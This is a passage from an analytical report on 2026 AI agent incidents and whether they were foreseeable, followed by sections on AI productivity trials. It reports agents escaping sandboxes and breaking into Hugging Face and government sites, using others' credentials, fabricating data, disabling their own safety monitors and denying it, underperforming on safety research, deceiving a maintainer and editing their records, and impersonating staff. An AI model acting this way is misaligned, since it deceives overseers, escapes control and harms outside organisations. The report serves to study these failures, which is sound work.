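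### Unforeseen, or a warning not acted on?

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports that OpenAI told Axios in September that its incidents resulted from insufficient security controls combined with models advancing faster than it had expected. OpenAI made this claim about unexpectedly fast progress after the incidents, and its earlier statements count against it. Since December 2025 the company had been preparing as though any new model might reach its High level for cybersecurity. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack. Hugging Face's first reaction, before it knew whose agents were responsible, was "This matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", according to Scientific American.

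Some of what the agents achieved was still new. AISI's cyber ranges had no defenders, whereas Hugging Face is a live business that detected the intrusion and cut the agents off. Hundreds of agents also shared discoveries and divided up work for several days, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, but in small groups and with an official tool. This large-scale cooperation is the best candidate for a real capability surprise. It is harder to judge how effective it was, because during the period investigated the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program and spent days on a problem that did not exist.

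OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. An internal team had seen both the message board and unauthorised internet use about 46 days before it began. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before it, and staff found proof of an administrator-level takeover six days before. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI had also discovered by 25 May that a model answering a routine question had used somebody else's exposed access key without permission. In a separate case, a model told to post its results only on the company's internal chat got around its sandbox and published them on a public website. Earlier models given the same job had given up on that part, according to a July explanation from OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

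In OpenAI's defence, some of these signs were ambiguous at the time. An alert about suspicious network activity means less when it comes from a test in which agents are supposed to practise hacking. The people who had seen the message board and those in charge of responding to incidents were evidently not sharing what they knew, since OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not recognise the board's significance even in early July. But a takeover of shared infrastructure is hard to mistake for normal test activity. OpenAI fixed the particular flaws and restarted the tests two days later without knowing how else the agents might get out.

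OpenAI's summary and its full report differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the summary says the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the full report says "could". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a further statement in which the company acknowledges seeing "early signs" of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

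An escape to the internet was foreseeable by 5 July at the latest, because one had already happened. A multi-day attack on another company was harder to foresee, but agents had used other people's credentials on Hugging Face as early as 13 May. The main failure was that OpenAI did not update its expectations. That was serious, but it is weak evidence that AI abilities had exceeded what informed people thought possible.

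### Impossible tasks, rewards and instructions

OpenAI later checked which ExploitGym tasks led agents to use the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because an agent stuck on a hard task runs for longer and has more opportunity to find the board. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning used the board more often.

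OpenAI's training had probably encouraged the behaviour that surprised the company, though unintentionally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Training by reward makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded the reward, and OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more frequent during one of the runs that produced the main model. The company had also deliberately trained that model to be persistent.

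After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that customers get, instead of the brief instructions OpenAI uses in research. OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the two rates. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

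If the result holds up, the behaviour depended heavily on instructions and scaffold, and a customer would be much less likely to encounter it. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs very large numbers of agents, and on the message board, one agent's discovery of a way into Hugging Face was enough to set hundreds of others to work. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring in response to the incident, so its claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of misconduct.

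### Tests with the internet left open by mistake

In Anthropic's three incidents, the models were wrongly told that there was no internet connection, which gave them some reason to treat every system they found as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents had no such reason. A human contractor given Anthropic's briefing might have made the same mistake, but that doesn't excuse the model that continued after judging that its target was probably real.

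Meta and Google have also disclosed cases from tests in which internet access was open by mistake. These too count as set-up errors, whatever else they involved. The incident involving the Australian government's Medicare portal is harder to classify. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face incident. "Hacking" can mean anything from exploiting an unknown flaw to opening a page that the site's owner forgot to protect, and only the first would be strong evidence of an agent's abilities.

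### OpenAI's disclosures in the autumn of 2026

On 16 September OpenAI published six further cases and promised to report others as it found them. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists them. In one, a user asked for the names and identification numbers of large lakes. The model worked out the right answer with a program, but the instructions also required a source from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. In another, an unreleased model wrote summaries to help itself continue long jobs, and in 27 of them it added instructions to ignore its normal constraints. The model that had used an exposed access key still could not find the figures it wanted, so it made them up.

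The agents' behaviour in these incidents was surprising, but none of it required unusual skill. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes OpenAI's caution that individual reports don't show how often such conduct occurs.

In October, OpenAI reported four more cases, all from June, and rated two of them critical. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, one began with a request for public information. The model got into an organisation's internal system, made changes there, kept its access after those changes had been reversed and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In the other, a government website rejected a model's request for data on hospital beds, and the model kept trying until it found a way to download 24 years of records. At several points its written reasoning included the question of whether this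 was ethical. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some answers correct and did not consistently flag how the first had obtained them.

In the third case, a model working on a cryptocurrency task could not get the test-network tokens it needed from the usual free sources, so it searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were publicly known and spent tokens from one of them. Tokens on this network have no monetary value, as Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* explains, so nobody lost money and the case was less dramatic than headlines suggested. The model's reasoning treated the tokens as effectively abandoned, and its final report left out where they came from. In the fourth case, an agent connected to the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, although it knew that web access was forbidden, and kept developing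 its method after the task ended.

OpenAI found three of the four cases only in August or September, and it discovered the wallet case on 25 September, 91 days after it happened. So when OpenAI formed its expectations for the July tests, it had not yet found much of the evidence in its own records. In October its reporting page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI may have searched the records from those months most thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack, so the list doesn't show that agents behaved worst then.

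Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which draws on the BBC, reports that OpenAI agents looking for public information tried to get past protections on websites, including the US Census Bureau's. They also republished data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, on another site. The government data was already public, so those incidents are better evidence of how agents respond to being blocked than of their ability to defeat security. The article also reports at least 53 cases in which an agent moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an outside service. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepts that this did not justify what the agents did.

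The totals of 19, 80 and 100 measure different things, so they don't establish a rising trend. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. It is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects the review to take months. California sued the company in November and counted 80 incidents. One incident can affect many organisations, and some organisations may decide that the contact was harmless.

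In September, OpenAI claimed in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct. But on 6 October an Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. Three days earlier, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had switched off safety alerts. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat system, and apparently applied this to the alerts too. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* quotes the company as saying it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

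The Astra case is consistent with OpenAI's September claim of improvement, since a model that misbehaves half as often still misbehaves sometimes. But the case shows that the remaining misconduct can affect the monitoring OpenAI uses to count it.

OpenAI's researchers also found a model doing less than it could. They noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on AI safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that this was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model classed the safety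 tasks as suspicious and underperformed without openly refusing. A low score can therefore reflect the wording of a task as well as a lack of ability.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Current models can easily write such scripts, but it is surprising that the agent did so and that a protective measure may have been the cause.

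### Does misconfiguration explain these cases?

Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach outside companies' computers, but not why they broke into them. The companies would have been safe if OpenAI had properly isolated its package service and someone had disconnected Anthropic's exercises from the internet.

Access alone rarely led to an intrusion. Anthropic found intrusions in only six of the many runs it reviewed, although most of the others may have given the model no reason to look outside. OpenAI's hundredfold result is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same while the instructions and scaffold changed. The cases in which access was intentional are even harder to reconcile with the argument. AISI deliberately left its connection open, and the model that uploaded its own file to cite it was using the web as its task required.

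The argument is stronger if developers' mistakes also include broken tasks and badly aimed rewards, which account for much of the agents' motive. The target set for o1 never started, the first agents on the message board lacked a file they needed, and ExploitGym contained tasks that no model could solve. But this broader argument is less reassuring, because ordinary work is full of missing files and refused requests, and OpenAI says it cannot ensure that every problem in its large training runs has an intended solution. It also doesn't fit the agents that weakened their monitoring in October, which were doing routine coding jobs.

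The table below lists the main cases. Where a developer did not record what it expected, the middle column gives the expectation that its set-up or instructions implied.

| Case | Expectation beforehand | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| o1 security exercise, 2024 | The target was running and nothing else was in reach | Set-up error, then behaviour |
| ROME, 2025 | The agent would keep to its tasks inside the sandbox | Behaviour, with weaker controls than assumed |
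| OpenAI's message board, May 2026 | Agents could not contact one another | Set-up error and behaviour |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents were isolated from each other and the internet | All three; the new capability was mainly large-scale cooperation |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google tests | There was no internet connection | Set-up error; also behaviour in at least one of Anthropic's runs |
| Internal system and hospital data, June 2026 | Agents would look up public information and respect a refusal | Behaviour |
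| Test-network wallet, June 2026 | The agent would use free test tokens | Behaviour |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Agents would leave safety systems alone | Behaviour |
| Astra on safety research | Effort would not depend on a task's stated purpose | Behaviour, with less ability on show than the model had |
| Email scripts, disclosed November 2026 | Training against hidden instructions would make agents safer | Behaviour, never carried out |

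## Tests and observations by people outside the developers

Apart from Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs, developers' disclosures mostly describe incidents without giving the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate rates. Outside testers sometimes publish both the number of incidents and the number of runs. Other outsiders have watched agents through public records, where they can count the runs that went wrong but not the total.

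### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%), agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

No single model took out-of-scope actions at that rate. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's.

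| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If the ten runs had fallen at random among the 78 runs of the two named models, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them about 2% of the time, so the difference between the two models is probably real. The 8.2% figure therefore depends on which models AISI chose to test. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline figure would have been one run in five.

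These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but some runs influenced others. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and it also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. One agent's conduct may therefore have led to several of the ten cases, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the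 runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. No agent could have reached an outsider without it, so the 8.2% partly reflects that access as well as the agents' tendencies. Because the developers' cyber filters were off, the exercise also can't show how many of the actions the filters would have stopped. Some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions, so the prompt that wrongly implied there was no permitted solution can't be the whole explanation. Determining how much it contributed would require separate rates for runs with the faulty prompt and runs with correct instructions.

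The 8.2% rate therefore applies to unfiltered models that had open internet access, were working on a very hard hacking problem, and had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

Outside experts disagreed about how to interpret the test. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*. She sees the behaviour as a form of an old problem, in which systems find shortcuts that satisfy their stated goal but not the intention behind it. This is a good reason not to treat the hacking as a new ability. However, AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, not for the deception of a volunteer programmer. Agents with the same kind of assignment kept to it in 112 of the 122 runs.

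Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a problem that is hard to fix, rather than a quirk of one company's training. AISI's results support this only weakly, since nine of the ten runs used one developer's model. His argument depends more on the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed themselves. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, thinks people have lumped these incidents together although they had different causes. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

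### AISI's comparison of two OpenAI models

In September AISI compared a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. It tested both models in a full simulation, again with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

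Because both models faced the same kind of test, the ratio between their rates, about 4.6 to 1, is more informative than either rate. But Astra may have completed more attacks because it was more capable, rather than more willing to go out of scope. The results would have been the same if each model had attempted an attack in 30% of its runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Separating ability from willingness would require a count of the failed attempts.

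OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol could still be true, because OpenAI based it on simulated coding work. Astra could stay within scope better in ordinary programming and also be more dangerous on hacking tasks when run without filters.

### Ordinary office tasks

Mitchell's objection has less force when nobody asked the agents to hack. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 study by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, describes agents doing routine work in the simulated network of an invented company. Irregular built the agents on publicly available models and gave them jobs such as looking up documents, helping with writing and maintaining backups. None of their instructions mentioned security.

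In one scenario, a user asked when the chief executive would step down and who the successor would be. The answer was in a document that only administrators could open, and the search agent reported that it had no access. A supervising agent, under instructions to accept no refusals, kept pressing the search agent until it found a flaw in the document system and read the file. In another, a user asked a backup agent to save a file that was in fact malware, and the server's security software blocked the download. Irregular said an agent was likely to stop at that point, but in some runs it tried to get past the block, and in one case it disabled the protection and saved the file.

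Irregular identifies four influences common to several of its cases: freedom to run any code, instructions that encourage initiative, error messages that draw attention to security, and agents that urge each other on. The instructions included phrases such as "this task is urgent", which Irregular says designers often add because they help agents finish their work. The scenarios show that an ordinary job can lead to an intrusion, but not that it often does, since Irregular says only that these events happened in some runs. Testers would have to run the same jobs many times with and without the urgent wording to find out how much it matters.

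*Agents of Chaos* describes a looser test of live agents. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to cause trouble. Agents followed orders from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a job when the state of the system showed that it had not. The researchers selected eleven cases as representative and also reported some of their failed attempts to mislead the agents. The selected cases are useful for learning what kinds of failure to expect, but they can't be used to estimate how often those failures occur.

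### An impossible task and a live website

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the prompt repeatedly told them never to give up or stop. Unlike AISI, Trajectory Labs left the model's built-in safeguards on. The company identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, could not confirm this.

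On 20 October about forty agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private records of FrontierMath tests. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a way for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, agents had sent 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy on the site. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading its agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

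If forty agents made those 36,411 requests over three hours, each made about five a minute. That is a modest pace for a program, so the total reflects how persistently software can repeat an action more than how many agents misbehaved.

The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and reached the real site again, and another agent found a new route after Trajectory Labs blocked the first. From 26 October Epoch AI agreed to further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November and admitted faults in its procedures, including running experiments without consent. The agents never reached private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).

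The available numbers don't give a reliable rate. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents at 80. If all 80 were running on 20 October, half of them probed the site, but the total may include agents from later days. In a separate part of the experiment with no network connection, agents tried to switch off a mock control and succeeded in all three complete runs, which is compatible with any underlying rate from about 29% upwards.

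Trajectory Labs designed the task to find out whether agents would break rules under pressure, so the rule-breaking is weak evidence that nobody expected it. A person told never to stop looking for something that doesn't exist would also run out of legitimate things to try. The result is more useful as a test of the model's safeguards, which did not prevent the rule-breaking. The company's own containment failed more clearly, because the agents left the copy of the site, where the company had expected them to stay.

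### Agents seen through public records

Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who met at an AI hackathon, had no access to the agents they studied, but found them in the public records of a free security service that opens suspicious web links in a remote browser. The agents were trying to use Alibaba's map service, Amap, to find the entrances that visitors use most at Chinese parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked their routine requests, they tried workarounds, including access keys that other people had left exposed in public code. While the agents were still running, the researchers left them a message and received replies. In one, an agent explained that Amap had blocked its sandbox.

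The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 recorded attempts between 28 September and 8 October, while TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026) reports more than 2,600. Most attempts failed. In a snapshot of 2,372 records, nearly half ended at an empty Amap page or a login prompt, and almost a quarter at a blank tab. One exposed key returned real data, and the agents obtained some visitor figures from cached copies of pages. Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main safeguards.

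There were far more attempts than tasks. By 4 October the researchers had 2,048 records covering only 216 places, or nine to ten records per place, and each run concerned one place, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*. The researchers thought that a handful of fast agents could have produced the 1,810 records from 4 October alone, so a chart of daily records could exaggerate the rise in misconduct.

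Tencent replied that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, and that some had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. It said its own Hunyuan models were not involved, denied any sign of deliberate targeting or coordination, and promised tighter network controls and monitoring. The reply confirmed the link the researchers had drawn to Tencent but contradicted their suspicion that the agents ran on Hunyuan models, though outsiders can't verify Tencent's denial. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) had pointed out at the time that the researchers' preliminary evidence was weak, because anyone can rent space on Tencent's cloud and no record identified the model.

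TechRadar questions how far the word "unintended" excuses the company. A task that asks for data only available behind Amap's defences gives an agent a strong reason to look for a way around them. Swarmchasers use "rogue" for any agent that goes beyond its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way. That definition covers both an agent that reads a cached page and one that breaks into a company.

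These records cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they include only agents that used that one security service. They omit agents that gave up when Amap first refused them and agents that found another way through. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce had the same problem in September, when it used records from this service to study other agents. It identified attempts to exploit flaws at three providers of public data and saw none succeed, but the records were incomplete.

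Researchers also depend on where agents happen to leave traces. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, mostly on an old German-language wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they used the wiki to share answers. The researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Thousands of new posts were easy to spot because the wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years. On a busy site, they might have gone unnoticed. The researchers did not see the agents' private reasoning or the agents that did the same task without posting.

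Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* attempts to provide a better denominator by logging everything that every visitor does on one deliberately vulnerable service. It uses hidden tests to identify AI agents among the visitors and has logged more than 16.6 million interactions. Since these include both conventional and agents' attacks, a lasting rise in the agents' share would be evidence of a real change. However, the service attracts people and programs looking for something to attack, so it can't measure how often agents stray during ordinary work.

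### Incident totals

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, includes a chart of 44 incidents, arranged by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it did to hide this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the cases came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by AI companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Companies choose what to publish and what to tell METR, and METR chooses hard tasks for its tests. The 44 cases can't be converted into an incident rate because they don't come from a common set of runs.

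METR used the collection to find out what kinds of misconduct occur, a purpose it suits better. METR concluded that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The lack of known cases is some evidence against such conduct, because METR had access to non-public information from four leading companies. But the collection would also lack any cases that agents successfully concealed.

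The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted over 1,600 reported incidents in 2026. An incident is counted only if someone notices what an agent did and thinks it worth reporting, so the total rises when more people use agents, when they watch them more closely, or when news coverage makes them more willing to report what they see.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose agents carry out a million jobs in January and misbehave in one out of 10,000, and people report a tenth of those 100 cases, or 10. In December the agents carry out five million jobs and misbehave in one out of 20,000, which makes 250 cases. If people now report three in ten of them, there are 75 reports. Monthly reports have risen more than sevenfold, although the share of jobs in which agents misbehave has halved.

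People who compile incident databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. They could count AISI's exercise as one incident, ten runs or nineteen actions. Figures also change as people repeat them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives 17 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, including 15 by Mythos 5, whereas AISI itself gives 19, including 17 by Mythos 5.

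### What the testers had expected

Few of these testers and observers wrote down a prediction. AISI came close when it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, a judgement that events later contradicted. AISI admits that it did not revisit this quickly enough as capabilities advanced, so part of its surprise came from applying the old judgement to newer models.

METR came closer to making a forecast in its May report. It judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, but expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated for days on a message board that nobody had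 authorised. This doesn't quite fit METR's description, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself and was not investigating them during the attack. Still, the incident should have been less surprising to anyone who had read the report. METR gave no probability, so its warning can't be scored for accuracy.

METR had also tested Anthropic's monitoring by having one of its researchers play the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR therefore concluded that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models. In October, two of OpenAI's agents switched off safety monitoring. These cases show how quickly a statement about "current models" can stop being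 useful, though they don't refute METR's conclusion, because the agents were newer models at a different company and OpenAI found out.

Others say they saw the incidents coming. Security specialists told Axios in August 2026 (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*) that agents leaving their test environments were nothing new. They were surprised that AI companies had only just encountered the problem and lacked the controls to see it as it happened. They spoke after the disclosures, so hindsight could have made the events seem more predictable. Irregular cites earlier research that is better evidence, because it had predicted and documented how agents working together can push each other into harmful actions. Irregular still calls the conduct in its own study unanticipated.

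In August, Hobbhahn told Scientific American that "This is going to happen more and more". If he meant the number of incidents, it could rise because agents are more widely used, even if their behaviour improved. To test whether agents are becoming more likely to misbehave, he would have to predict a rate under stated conditions, such as the share of runs in AISI's next exercise in which agents take out-of-scope actions.

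## Trials of agents in real work

In two trials of AI at work, one with experienced programmers and one with novices in a biology laboratory, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Both trials used models from 2025. Studies with newer models are more favourable, but they suggest that AI speeds up some parts of a job much more than the whole.

### METR's trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on well-known open-source projects for five years on average. The developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none,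 but they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the low end is a slowdown. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

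Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well. The AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. Many of these conditions don't apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. But the experts had received detailed information about the projects and the trial's design, so the unusual setting doesn't excuse their forecasts.

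The trial measured how much AI helped people, not how much an agent can do alone. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves but typically left out documentation and important tests.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

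METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 15 of the 100 hours. If she holds back those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

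A participant in the first trial describes doing much the same in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the 19% slowdown may be too pessimistic an estimate for programming as a whole. This behavior doesn't explain the developers' forecasting error, though, because they made their forecasts for the tasks they had submitted.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models could help 153 novices with three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Over eight weeks, one group could use the internet, while another could also use models available in mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

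| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were about five successes in the first group and four in the second, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. But a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the group with language models. The forecasters expected far too much of that group, partly because they underestimated how hard laboratory work is even without AI. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions, and virologists made the least accurate ones despite knowing the most about the work.

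This trial provides little evidence about autonomy, because the novices did the physical work and the models could only advise them. It also provides no direct evidence about the models of 2026. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their expectations, giving a median forecast of 7% for the assisted group in a 2026 repeat.

### More code than finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (sets of proposed code changes that the project has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company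 met its ambitious target two months early.

The share of the increase due to AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate the effect because it grows as people gain experience with the tools. The company did not limit spending on the commercial AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than a typical firm's.

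Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. This fits the slowdown that METR found in large, mature projects.

The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but flaws that make software harder to maintain could take longer to appear.

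*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows the gap between writing code and finishing software more clearly. It covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who adopted successive AI tools, from autocomplete to agents working on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

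Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. If AI writes code faster but people still have to review it and prepare releases, those people limit how much software comes out. The economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. That is low, meaning that each needs the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, finished output *Y* depends on the amount of code *C* and human effort *H* as

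Y = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where all three start at 1 and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Someone could therefore forecast AI's coding ability correctly and still expect far too much new software.

### Research questions and freelance projects

Agents also did well at the engineering part of research and poorly at the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The two papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

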